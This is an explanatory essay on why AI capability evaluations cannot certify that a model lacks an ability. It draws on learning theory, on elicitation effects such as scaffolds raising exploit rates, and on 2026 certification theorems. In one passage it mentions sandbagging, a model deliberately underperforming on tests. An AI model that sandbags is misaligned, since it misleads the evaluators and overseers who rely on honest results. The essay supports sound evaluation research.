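# When capability evaluations can be trusted if no one can certify that testing is finished

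## What it means for a search of a model's capabilities to be complete

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines a capability evaluation as a measurement of whether an AI model can solve a specific task, and to what degree. The task might be answering a set of exam questions, repairing a broken program or breaking into a computer network. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these evaluations before a model is released, and the results inform decisions about whether to release it and what safeguards to put around it.

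The people who make those decisions often want to establish that a model lacks an ability, which is much harder than establishing that it has one. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe because it could not help anyone build a biological weapon. Balesni and colleagues wrote in late 2024 that developers were relying mainly on arguments of this kind.

### Why a success settles more than a failure

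When evaluators ask a model to find a security hole in a program, success shows that it can, but failure shows only that it didn't on that occasion, with that prompt and those tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). A model that fails a test may still have the capability.

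The asymmetry comes from the definition of "capability", which here means something a model can do under some feasible way of using it, whether or not a given test shows it. Evaluators can prove that a model has a capability by finding one way that works, but to disprove it they would have to rule out every feasible way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, last revised June 2026) gives a simpler example, the claim that "some raven is not black". A single white raven verifies the claim, but no number of black ravens refutes it, because the next one could still be white. This is why Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, hold that evaluations can set lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds.

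A pass settles whether a model has a capability only if the test is sound. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes it meets the intended goal. A model that saw the answers during training can pass an exam without having the skill it is meant to test. A model can also pass by luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as a probability of success and sets two thresholds. Below the lower one, a correct answer is practically impossible, and above the higher one, the model solves the task reliably. The model occasionally solves tasks that fall between the two. One success on a sound test therefore proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes, which may already be too much if the ability is dangerous.

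Programmers ran into the same problem decades ago. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing a program serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The same is true of capability evaluations, which can show that a model has a dangerous ability but never that it has none.

Dijkstra's own example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2 to the power of 54 different multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion. Trying them all is possible in principle, but at some tens of microseconds each it would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra's remark has an exception when the set of inputs is small, because testers can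 then prove the absence of bugs by trying every input.

For the larger cases, Dijkstra proposed arguing from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. This rarely works with AI models, because nobody can yet derive a list of a large model's abilities from the billions of numbers that make it up. Balesni and colleagues mention a trivial exception. The architecture and training data of GPT-2, a text model from 2019, are enough to show that it cannot process audio. For less trivial abilities, evaluators mostly rely on black-box evaluation, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs.

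### Three searches in one evaluation

Evaluators who report that a model cannot do something dangerous have looked for the ability and not found it. They may have stopped too early in deciding which capabilities to test for, in trying different ways of using the model, or in repeating the attempt.

Take the choice of capabilities. In the account that Balesni and colleagues give, evaluators start from the ways in which a model might cause harm and work out a graph of the capabilities that this would take, with arrows to show how they depend on one another. They choose tasks that measure these capabilities, run the model to estimate its chance of solving each task, and combine the results into an overall probability that the model has the capability they worry about. (In practice evaluators usually leave the graph implicit.)

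All of this assumes that the graph includes every relevant capability that could let the system cause harm in the given setting, a condition Balesni and colleagues call capability set completeness. They recommend a varied group of experts and regular updates, but concede that "there is no agreed upon procedure to ensure completeness". The range of harmful capabilities is vast, and new models may have abilities that nobody had thought of. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, also trained on genomic data, that spots biological threats humans miss. Such a gap doesn't show up in the results, because a capability that nobody listed gets no tasks and so produces no failures or surprising scores.

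Even if a list of capabilities is complete, some of them may have no tasks that test them. Balesni and colleagues therefore also assume either that the tasks cover the whole graph or that poor results on the existing tests reliably predict poor results on the missing ones.

For each capability on the list, evaluators then have to find a good way of using the model. This work, called elicitation, includes prompts, tools, computing power, further training and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case in which elicitation made a large difference. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When Google's Project Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of them on a single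 attempt and 100% when given several.

The 5% described the model in one set-up, and anyone who took it as a fact about the model in general would have been badly wrong. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that any capability claim that doesn't specify how testers elicited the capabilities is a claim about a testing configuration. Balesni and colleagues ask for elicitation that brings a model close to the ceiling of its abilities, or for a way to extrapolate to that ceiling. They add that the best techniques change too quickly to set fixed rules for when elicitation is sufficient. Their condition also requires that the model not sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a safety case based only on behaviour has to assume that the model cooperates.

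The last search, repeating the same prompt, is the most tedious and the easiest to cut short. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once can work the next time. If a model solves a task once in 50 attempts on average, ten independent attempts will all fail about 82% of the time. A failure may also come from ambiguous wording, or from software that marks a correct answer wrong, which is why *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation and not yet a diagnosis.

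Thoroughness in one search does not make up for gaps in another. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, show why repeating a prompt does not make up for poor elicitation. They argue that most benchmarks implicitly follow a model from human testing, in which a score is the true ability plus a random error that averages out to zero. For AI systems, they add shifts that depend on the wording of the question, on settings such as the degree of randomness, and on context, such as the instructions that come before the question. If evaluators run the same prompt a hundred times, the random error largely averages out, but the other shifts are the same in every run, so the average may be stable but far too low.

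Testing 20 capabilities, with 50 ways of using the model for each and 100 attempts at each of those, already takes 100,000 runs, and a single run may last hours. Evaluators have to cut back somewhere, and their choice affects how strongly a null result (a test run in which the capability never appeared) suggests that the model lacks the capability.

### What an evaluator might have at the end

The answer an evaluator records when testing stops could be based on any of four quite different things, which people easily confuse.

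- A correct estimate. The answer is true. An evaluator who tries one prompt, gives up and declares that the model lacks the ability may well be right, but has no good way of knowing it.
- A procedure that converges on a correct estimate. Its answers become right at some point and stay right from then on. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an ornithologist who says "all ravens are black" after the first black raven and sticks to this until a raven of another colour turns up. Whichever way the world is, the ornithologist ends up with the right answer about the ravens observed. But, in a phrase of William James that the entry quotes, "no bell tolls" when this has happened.
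- An estimate with a stated error probability. Here the evaluator can say, at the moment of stopping, that a search of this kind goes wrong at most 5% of the time, say, provided that certain assumptions hold. To certify a claim means to establish it in this sense.
- A signal that the search is over. Something tells the evaluator that further testing cannot change the answer. A success on a sound test is such a signal for the question whether the model can do a task at all. For a failure, the evaluator would have to know that nothing remains to try.

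The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* defines a method as converging to a hypothesis by a certain time if it gives that hypothesis at every time from then on. This definition shows the weakness of the ornithologist's position, because whether a method has converged by today depends on the results it will give on every later day.

A stopping rule is the condition under which evaluators end their search, and meeting it does not show that the search is complete. Evaluators can follow a clear rule, such as stopping after 100 prompts or when the money runs out, and still not know whether the next prompt would have worked.

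### A list of 1,000 prompts

An example with made-up numbers shows how the four differ. A model may have an ability that exactly one prompt unlocks. The evaluators know that this prompt, if it exists, is on a list of 1,000 and works every time. They try prompts from the list at random, without repeats, and every attempt fails.

If the working prompt is on the list, the chance of having missed it after *n* attempts is 1 − *n*/1,000. That chance is 90% after 100 attempts, 50% after 500, and 5% after 950. After all 1,000 it is zero, which settles the question for this ability and this list.

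An evaluator who says after 100 prompts that the model lacks the ability may be right. The procedure converges on the correct answer if the evaluator keeps working through the list and changes the answer when a prompt works. After 950 prompts, the evaluator can state a 5% probability of error, but can tell that the search is over only at the end of the list.

The 90% is the chance that a search of 100 prompts would miss a working prompt that exists, not the chance that the model has the ability. To work out the second chance, the evaluators also need an estimate of it from before the test. If that estimate was 50%, 100 failures should lower it only to about 47%, and 950 failures should lower it to just under 5%.

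One pass through the list rules out a miss only if the evaluators know the full list, keep track of which prompts they have tried, and can be sure that a working prompt works every time. If they don't keep track and sometimes draw the same prompt again, 1,000 draws still leave a 37% chance of a miss, and no number of draws brings it to zero. If the working prompt works only half the time, one pass through the full list leaves a 50% chance of a miss, and five passes leave about 3%.

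Real evaluations rarely have such a list, because people can always write another prompt, build another scaffold or train the model a little further. The formula can't give a number without the length of the list. After 100 failures, the chance of a miss is 50% if there are 200 prompts and 99.99% if there are a million. If the list is endless, its items can't all have the same chance of being drawn, so "a random prompt" has no meaning until someone specifies how to draw one.

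The evaluators' answer can still converge on the right one. If they number the prompts and try them in order, they will eventually reach a working prompt, provided one exists and works every time. Until then they can keep answering "no". But they can no longer give a percentage, or say at any point that they have finished. To recover a percentage, they need a further assumption, for example that working prompts make up at least a certain share of the ones they draw. No run of failures can establish that assumption. Each of the following cases uses a different assumption to make the search complete.

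## Gold's theorem on learning that converges without a signal that it has finished

Evaluators who work through an endless list of prompts, answering "no" until one works and "yes" from then on, will end up with the right answer. If a prompt works, they know their answer is final, but if none ever does, they can never be sure that "no" is final. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold worked out what such procedures can and cannot achieve in separate papers in the March 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Gold's best-known paper, *Language Identification in the Limit*, followed in 1967 and studied how a learner could pick up a language from examples.

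In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) loosened the ordinary idea of a decision procedure, a program that takes a question, prints "yes" or "no" and stops. He allowed the program to change its answer any finite number of times and did not require that anyone be able to tell whether it has finished. Its last answer must still be correct. Anyone who always trusts the latest answer will make a finite number of mistakes and then be right for good, but, as Putnam put it, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

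Loosening the definition lets programs settle questions they could not settle before. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever halt. A trial-and-error procedure can do so by printing "no", running the program, and changing its answer to "yes" if the program halts.

Gold asked about learning whole sets instead of answering single yes-or-no questions. His abstract, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, defines a language as a set of strings over some alphabet. The learner knows which languages are possible but not which one it has been given. It receives one piece of information at a time and makes a guess after each, forever. The class of possible languages is learnable if there is a single algorithm whose guesses, for every language in the class, are all the same and all correct after some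 finite time.

The information can come in two forms. A text lists only strings in the language, in any order, and includes each one at least once. An informant lists strings both inside and outside the language and labels each by whether it belongs.

Gold contrasted this with a stricter requirement, that the learner announce at some finite time that its guess is final, and be right. People who commission a capability evaluation usually want something like that announcement, but Gold's definition of learning requires only convergence.

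### Why every finite set is learnable

The strings can stand for anything, so we can use whole numbers as an example. A learner that always guesses the set of numbers that have appeared so far identifies every finite set from a text. If the set is {2, 5, 9} and the text begins 5, 5, 2, 5, 9, the guesses are {5}, {5}, {2, 5}, {2, 5} and {2, 5, 9}. Every member of the set eventually appears, and because the set is finite, there is a point by which all of them have appeared. From then on the guess is correct and never changes, because a text contains no numbers from outside the set.

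The same learner cannot announce that it has finished, and no other learner can do so for all finite sets. If it had declared {2, 5} final after four numbers, it would have been wrong, because 9 appeared later. There is also no deadline by which the guess must be right, since a text may repeat 5 a million times before 2 appears. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) shows that there is no such deadline for any two languages that share a string. Whatever the deadline, a text can contain only shared strings until then and continue with whichever of the two languages the learner did not guess.

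### An adversary that forces endless changes of mind

Gold proved that no learner can identify a class from a text if the class contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes the setting as a contest between an algorithm and an adversary who chooses the order of the examples, and the proof is easiest to follow in that form.

Let the infinite set be all the whole numbers from 1 up. The adversary presents 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1}. The learner must eventually do so, because otherwise it fails on the endless run of 1s, which is a text for {1}. The adversary then adds 2 and alternates between 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then adds 3, and so on. If the learner never makes the required guess at some stage, it fails on a finite set. Otherwise, the text contains every whole number from 1 up, and the learner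 fails on the infinite set because it changes its guess infinitely often.

A bolder learner that guesses "all the numbers" after seeing 1,000 different ones also fails, because if the set contains only those 1,000, no later example will correct the guess. The proof holds regardless of the learner's memory, computing power or built-in preferences. Johnson stresses that it covers learners with biases as well as those without, which several psychologists and philosophers had missed.

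The class is unlearnable because of the way its sets nest inside each other. Johnson notes that an infinite class of languages is trivially learnable if no two of them share a sentence, since the first example identifies the language. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a class is learnable exactly when each language in it has a finite sample that is not contained in any of the class's other languages that lie wholly inside it. The set of all whole numbers has no such sample here, because any finite sample of it is itself one of the finite sets in the class.

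### What reliable negative examples change

An informant removes the obstacle. The learner can guess "all the numbers" until the informant reports a number that does not belong, and from then on guess exactly the numbers the informant has confirmed. If the set contains all the numbers, the first guess is correct and the learner never has to change it. If the set is finite, the informant eventually reports a number outside it, and the learner then behaves like the one that identifies every finite set.

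A more general method, which Gold called identification by enumeration, lists all the candidates and always guesses the first that fits the data. An informant eventually rules out each wrong candidate ahead of the right one by labelling a string on which the two disagree. A text can leave the method stuck on a candidate that is too large, because no string in the text will contradict a candidate that contains the whole true language. Gold found that even the context-sensitive languages, a rich class in the standard classification of grammars, are learnable from an informant, but that not even the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, are learnable from a text.

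A learner given negative examples still gets no signal that it has finished when there are infinitely many strings to label. Even if the informant has confirmed that every number up to a million belongs to the language, the next one may be the first that does not.

### A profile of five capabilities

Gold wrote about grammars and Putnam about computation, so applying their results to capability evaluations extends their work and depends on how well the analogy holds. A model's capability profile (the full record of which tasks it can do) corresponds to the language, and the evaluator corresponds to the learner. A success on a sound test is a positive example, but a failure is not a reliable negative example because another way of using the model might have worked.

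Suppose evaluators care about five capabilities: translating a contract, repairing a program, finding a security flaw, exploiting that flaw, and taking over a small network. A model can have or lack each one, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible profiles. The model in this example has the first four, but it can exploit the flaw only when it has a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs.

| Test | Result | Guess: "exactly what has appeared" | Profiles that still fit |
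|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Translate | success | translate | 16 |
| 2. Repair | success | translate, repair | 8 |
| 3. Exploit, plain prompt | failure | no change | 8 |
| 4. Find a flaw | success | translate, repair, find | 4 |
| 5. Take over a network | failure | no change | 4 |
| 200. Exploit, with debugger | success | translate, repair, find, exploit | 2 |

After the fifth test, the evaluators have tested each capability once, and their record matches that of a model with only three of the capabilities. If a failure reliably showed that the model lacked a capability, only one profile would remain and the evaluators could announce that they were done. Here, treating failures as reliable would have ruled out the true profile, and a learner that never reconsiders an excluded candidate could not have recovered it.

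The guess becomes correct at test 200 and stays correct. The evaluators can't tell that this has happened, because a model that can also take over a network would have produced the same results so far. They could be certain they had finished only if the model had all five capabilities and they had seen all five.

Convergence here requires that every member of the set appear at least once, a condition Gold included in his definition of a text. For an evaluation, the search must eventually find a way to elicit each capability the model has. Evaluators who send the same plain prompt forever do not meet this condition, so they would settle on three capabilities and remain wrong.

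Gold's impossibility theorem applies to open-ended abilities, but not to a list of five, which has finitely many profiles. A model might be able to carry out plans of up to 10 steps, up to 11, up to some other limit, or of any length. These possibilities are nested as the proof requires. No method that relies only on successes is guaranteed to converge on the right one, although evaluators can keep raising the number of steps they have seen the model complete.

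How much this matters in practice is debatable. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that has not hindered calculator makers. The examples that defeat every learner may not occur in practice. Evaluators also choose their own tests, so no adversary is holding back the informative ones. But they don't know which prompt or tool will work, and an obscure one can delay a success for as long as an adversary could. The missing signal is therefore a practical problem even where endless changes of mind are not a concern.

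### Claims that evidence can verify, refute or settle in the limit

The philosopher Kevin Kelly developed these ideas into a general account of scientific inquiry in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996). Its central definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, classify claims by what a growing body of evidence can establish about them.

- A claim is verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite set of observations will eventually prove it.
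- A claim is refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite set of observations will eventually disprove it.
- A claim is decidable if it is both.
- A claim is decidable in the limit if some method is sure to converge on the right answer about it, with or without a signal.

All four depend on background assumptions. For capability claims, the natural ones are that tests are sound, that the search eventually finds a working method wherever one exists, and that a failure proves nothing about methods nobody has tried. For these claims, those assumptions lead to the following results.

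| Claim | Verifiable | Refutable | Decidable in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model solved X on this attempt | yes | yes | yes |
| The model can do X | yes | no | yes |
| The model cannot do X | no | yes | yes |
| The model can do exactly three named tasks out of five | no | no | yes |
| The model can carry out plans of any length | no | no | no |

"The model cannot do X", the claim that a safety argument usually needs, has the same standing as "all ravens are black".

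The claim that the model can do exactly three tasks has a part that testing can verify (it can do at least these three) and a part that testing can refute (it can do no others). After the model has succeeded at all three, only the refutable part remains open. By Gold's theorem, the last claim, about plans of any length, can't be settled even in the limit. If a method could settle it, a learner could guess "any length" whenever the method returned yes and "the longest plan so far" whenever it returned no. That learner would identify a class that Gold proved unlearnable.

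Kelly proved that a method can settle a question in the limit exactly when each possible answer can be written as a list, perhaps an endless one, of refutable claims joined by "or". If working prompts work every time, "the model can do X" can be written this way, as "prompt 1 works, or prompt 2 works", and so on. Such lists are enough because a method can merge the lists for all the answers into one and always give the answer that the first unrefuted claim belongs to. The true answer has at least one claim that will never be refuted. Only finitely many claims come before the first such claim, and evidence refutes them one by one, so the method eventually settles on the true answer. Putnam used the same technique in 1965 to determine exactly which questions a trial-and-error procedure can answer.

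### What an evaluator may say in the meantime

Convergence in the limit does not restrict what an evaluator concludes at any given time. An evaluator could ignore every result for ten years, declare the model harmless throughout, only then start to follow the evidence, and still converge. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a longstanding objection, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon made in 1991, that the aim of convergence is compatible with "any crazy behaviour in the short run".

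Learning theorists reply by requiring a procedure to converge with as few changes of answer as possible. Putnam had already singled out questions that a procedure can answer with at most *k* changes, where *k* is the same for every input. For a single capability, one change is enough if the evaluator starts with "cannot" and switches to "can" at the first success. An evaluator who starts with "can" and sees only failures must eventually switch to "cannot", or never be right about a model that lacks the ability. A later success may then force a second change. An evaluator who has seen only failures and wants to keep changes to a minimum must therefore answer "cannot" or "no opinion yet".

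A limit on the total number of changes of verdict would not rule out the ten-year evaluator, who might change only once. Under the stricter theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a method that minimizes changes may adopt only the simplest hypothesis that still fits the evidence, where "simplest" has a technical meaning based on which hypotheses evidence can verify. An evaluator who still says "cannot" after a success on a sound test breaks this rule.

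For the five capabilities, the simplest profile that fits is the one with the fewest capabilities, so following the rule means guessing exactly the capabilities that have appeared. Each change of mind adds a capability, so there can be at most five changes. If the list of capabilities has no fixed length, the number of changes has no such limit.

The reply answers only part of Salmon's objection. It limits how often the evaluators will change their minds but not when, so a profile that has changed four times may change again tomorrow or in three years. It also favours "cannot" over "can" simply because "cannot" is easier to correct later. That justifies adopting "cannot" as a working hypothesis but not releasing a model based on it, since a dangerous ability that was wrongly ruled out may cause harm before evaluators correct the mistake. The rule equally permits "no opinion yet", which often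 describes the evidence better.

### What noise in the results changes

All of this treats a success as proof. Real test results contain random errors, and the two possible errors have very different effects.

The theory needs little change if some prompts work only some of the time. Evaluators can retry old prompts as they add new ones, trying the first, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. If attempts are independent, a prompt that sometimes works will eventually succeed with probability 1.

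False successes are worse, because a learner that guesses "exactly what has appeared" never removes a capability from its guess. Suppose the grading software wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts. If a model cannot do a task, the chance of at least one false success is 63% after 100 attempts and above 99.99% after 1,000. The learner would eventually credit every model with all five capabilities.

Evaluators then have to compare success rates, and no finite set of results strictly proves or disproves a claim about a rate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, even a million tails in a row are logically consistent with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Suppes (1998), in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, criticised the book for trying to replace probability with computability, which he called "an extravagant thesis". The criticism is fair for noisy tests. Kelly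 and Konstantin Genin have since extended the theory to statistical claims, where a good method is one whose chance of giving the right answer approaches 100% as the sample grows.

That chance need not rise steadily. Suppose a model without the ability passes 1% of the time, a model with it passes 20% of the time, and evaluators say "can" if more than 10% of attempts succeed. With 19 attempts, they recognise a capable model 92% of the time. With 20 attempts, this falls to 79%, because they now need three successes instead of two. With 100 attempts, it is above 99%. Genin showed in 2018 that common statistical methods are prone to such drops, and that in many situations the drops can be kept small.

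In the same example, probability lets the evaluators stop at 100 attempts and state how often their rule goes wrong, which neither Gold's learner nor Putnam's procedure could do. They can do this because they assumed a gap between 1% and 20%. If a capable model's rate could be anything above 1%, no fixed number of attempts would be enough for every case. The calculation also doesn't cover tools or prompts that nobody has tried. To certify a whole profile from a finite number of tests, evaluators need assumptions that connect the tests they ran to the ones they didn't. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski published theorems on this in 2026.

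## The 2026 theorems on certifying capabilities from finite tests

A capability claim usually covers far more tasks than anyone tests. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study when results on the tested tasks can certify a claim about all of them. They show that evaluators can certify a model's average failure rate in many settings at once, sometimes with surprisingly few tests. But without further assumptions about the model, certifying that it never fails, or fails on only a small number of inputs, can take an enormous number of tests.

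### What the theory means by a capability and a guarantee

In this theory, a task consists of a probability distribution over test items (questions, prompts or scenarios) and a judge that scores the model's output. For the item "17 + 25", the judge might record 0 for the answer 42 and 1 for anything else. The risk, μ_t(*f*), is the average score of model *f* on task *t*. With this judge, it is the failure rate. The task family, *T*, is the set of all tasks that the claim covers.

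A capability, *C_T*(*f*), is any summary of how the model performs across the whole family. It could be the list of its failure rates on each task, which Wu and colleagues call the risk profile, or only the highest of those rates.

This definition is narrower than "something the model can do under some feasible way of using it", because the theory holds the model fixed during testing. In practice, *f* is one configuration of a model with its instructions, tools and scaffold. A better scaffold creates a new *f*, which the old certificate does not cover.

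An evaluation protocol is a rule for choosing test items, possibly in light of earlier results, together with a rule for turning the finite record into an estimate *Ĉ*. The protocol meets the (ε, δ) guarantee if, for every model in the class under consideration,

Pr( distance between *Ĉ* and *C_T*(*f*) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the capability is a list of failure rates and ε = δ = 0.05, there must be at least a 95% chance that all the estimates are within 5 percentage points of the true rates. A protocol that meets this standard has a stated error probability when it stops, which convergence in the limit does not provide.

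### One set of tests for a thousand environments

Suppose 1,000 hospitals want to use the same medical chatbot, and each wants to know how often the chatbot will answer its patients wrongly. Wu and colleagues would call each hospital an environment, a distribution of questions with its own failure rate. Testing the chatbot separately for each hospital takes about 2,100 questions per hospital by a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), or 2.1 million in total.

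If the hospitals' questions have nothing in common, evaluators can't do much better. To prove this, Wu and colleagues imagine that each environment contains a single question, and a separate coin flip decides whether the model gets it wrong 40% or 60% of the time. Evaluators then can't learn anything about one question from results on the others. Telling 40% from 60% takes a number of attempts proportional to 1/ε², so *m* environments take a number proportional to *m*/ε². For 1,000 environments and ε = 0.05, *m*/ε² is 400,000, which must still be multiplied by a constant. Estimating only the worst environment's failure rate doesn't help, because any environment might be the worst.

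Patients at different hospitals ask many of the same questions. Suppose there is a bank of a million questions, and each hospital's patients ask a quarter of them, each question equally often. The evaluators can then draw test questions at random from the whole bank, and each hospital can use the ones that fall in its quarter. Fewer than 10,000 tests are enough to give every hospital the 2,100 or so it needs.

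The general method, importance weighting, works the same way. Evaluators draw every test item *z* from one shared distribution *q*. For environment *i*, they multiply each score by the weight *p_i*(*z*)/*q*(*z*), the item's probability in that environment divided by its probability in the test. In the hospital example, a question from the hospital's own quarter has a weight of 4 and any other question has a weight of 0. The expected average of the weighted scores equals the failure rate in environment *i*.

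The price is extra noise. If an environment often uses items that the test rarely includes, a few results with huge weights dominate its estimate. The chi-squared divergence measures this problem. It is the average squared weight minus 1:

χ²(*p_i*‖*q*) = E_q[(*p_i*/*q*)²] − 1.

The chi-squared radius, *V*, is the largest divergence of any environment from *q*, when *q* is chosen to make that largest divergence as small as possible. If all environments are identical, *V* is 0. If each covers half of a shared bank, the weights are 0 and 2, and *V* is at most 1. If each covers a quarter, *V* is at most 3, and it is exactly 3 if four of the environments divide the bank between them. For *m* environments that don't overlap, *V* is *m* − 1.

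Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed for the whole risk profile is at most of the order of

(1 + *V*) · log(*m*/δ) / ε².

With *m* = 1,000, *V* = 3 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 4 × 9.9 / 0.0025, or about 16,000. But it leaves out a constant, and with the constants used in the proof, the number is about 307,000.

That larger number comes from the proof. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the variance of a weighted score is at most 1 + *V*. The evaluators split the results into 24 groups of 12,800. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average falls far from its expected value, each group's average has at most a 1 in 8 chance of being off by more than 5 points. The evaluators then take the median of the 24 averages, so that a few groups with large errors don't distort the result. The median can be off by more than 5 points only if at least half of the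 groups are, which has a probability below 1 in 20,000. Adding up this risk over 1,000 hospitals gives at most a 5% chance that any hospital's estimate is off by more than 5 points.

The number of tests needed depends on the number of environments only through its logarithm. Going from 1,000 environments to a million, with *V* still at 3, takes about 70% more tests. Wu and colleagues show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, even when *V* is at most 1. Greater precision adds far more tests, with 25 times as many needed to narrow the margin from 5 percentage points to 1.

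The number of environments can even be infinite if a finite number of them come close to all the rest. For example, prompts might have 100 on-off features, with each environment having its own probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, of switching on each feature independently. There are 2^100 possible prompts, but nearby probabilities produce nearly the same mix of them. The bound for this family grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, and for ε = δ = 0.05 it comes to about 42,000 tests before constants.

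The guarantee depends only on the evaluators choosing the test items at random, so it holds regardless of how the model works inside.

### When the tests and the environments barely overlap

The saving disappears if an environment consists mostly of things the test rarely includes. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, and a customer who drives only in a snowy region. Suppose snow appears in 1 test drive in 100,000, and the car either copes with it every time or fails every time. There is a 90% chance that none of 10,000 random test drives involves snow. By Srivastava's bound, any method of estimating this customer's failure rate from the results has a worst-case expected error of at least 23 percentage points.

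Evaluators who know about the snowy region can avoid this by running half of their test drives in snow. This is why they choose *q* with all the environments in mind.

*V* may not always measure the difficulty correctly. Wu and colleagues prove that evaluators need at least on the order of (1 + *V*)/ε² tests, but their proof assumes that no environment puts far more probability than the test distribution does on inputs that are extremely rare in testing. To see why they need this assumption, suppose that 0.5% of an environment's questions come from a region to which the test distribution gives a probability of about 1 in 8 million. Those questions can change the environment's failure rate by at most half a percentage point, so evaluators who allow an error of 5 points can ignore them. Yet the same questions raise the chi-squared divergence to about 200. Wu and colleagues suggest that a version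 of *V* that disregards such regions might close the gap.

### A hidden block of failures

People often want to know about every case rather than the average. A bank may want software that adds every pair of numbers correctly, and a developer may want to establish that no prompt gets a model to produce a dangerous recipe. Wu and colleagues prove a negative result about such claims (Theorem 3.10).

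The theorems apply to models that take inputs of *n* bits, so there are 2^*n* possible inputs. The evaluator must estimate how many of these the model fails on, to within an error of *M*. If the number of queries times (2*M* + 1) is at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs, no protocol can succeed with probability 2/3 or more on every model.

If inputs are 40 bits long, there are about 1.1 trillion of them. With an allowed error of 500,000, evaluators who make just under 275,000 queries (a quarter of the number of inputs, divided by 1,000,001) cannot reliably tell a model that never fails from one that fails on a million inputs.

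In the proof, a coin flip determines which model is tested. On heads, the model never fails. On tails, it fails on a block of 1,000,001 consecutive inputs, at a random place, and nowhere else. Evaluators who follow a fixed strategy make the same queries they would make for the perfect model until they see a failure, so those queries come from a fixed list of at most 275,000 inputs. The chance that a randomly placed block includes any of these is at most 275,000 × 1,000,001 / 2^40, or about 1/4.

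Therefore, with probability at least 3/4, the evaluators see only successes whichever way the coin landed, so they must give the same estimate in both cases. An estimate of 500,000 or less is off by more than 500,000 if the block exists, and a higher estimate is off by more than 500,000 if it does not. Any estimate is off by that much at least half the time in this situation, and so at least 3/8 of the time overall. Evaluators who choose their queries at random do no better, since a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones.

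A small, simple model can produce such a block, because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. This takes a circuit whose size grows in proportion to the number of bits. The theorem therefore still holds when restricted to small circuits, even when the queries outnumber the bits needed to describe the circuit. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but prove theirs only for circuits.

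### A million failures among a trillion inputs

The failing model in this example fails on fewer than one in a million inputs. The theorem does not rule out bounding that rate. If 275,000 random inputs all pass, evaluators can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 11 in a million (by the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean tests). That bound still allows 12 million failing inputs. About 3.3 million random queries would have a 95% chance of hitting the block of failing inputs. Running that many is feasible for a program that adds numbers, but not for tests that each take an hour.

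Certifying zero error is much harder. In that case, the theorem applies to any number of queries up to a quarter of all the inputs, which is 275 billion.

Whether one failure in a million matters depends on how the inputs arise. A 40-bit input could be a pair of numbers to add, each from 0 to about a million. A model might add correctly except when the first number is 700,001, and so fail on about a million inputs. Someone who adds random numbers will almost never notice, but a customer whose account number is 700,001 will see the model fail every time. The positive theorem could have covered this customer only if the evaluators had treated sums beginning with 700,001 as a separate environment.

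Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability are often of the second type. If a prompt "succeeds" when it unlocks the ability, a developer who rules the ability out is claiming that no prompt succeeds. A low average success rate over random prompts gives little assurance, because people who want the ability will not choose their prompts at random.

### Structure that makes perfection testable

In the negative theorem, the failures can be anywhere. Evaluators may need far fewer tests if they know something about what failures look like. In the addition example, if they knew that a model that got one sum wrong would also get every other sum with the same first number wrong, they could be certain after about a million tests, one for each first number.

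Wu and colleagues give a more extreme case. A parity function reports whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a string of bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If evaluators know that a model computes some parity function, but not whether it is the right one, each random test has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong one. A wrong function has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 such tests.

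Testers can even tell when they have finished. For 40-bit inputs, they can test the 40 strings that contain a single 1. The model's answer to each string shows whether its output depends on the position of the 1, so these 40 tests identify the function completely and determine the answers to the other trillion inputs.

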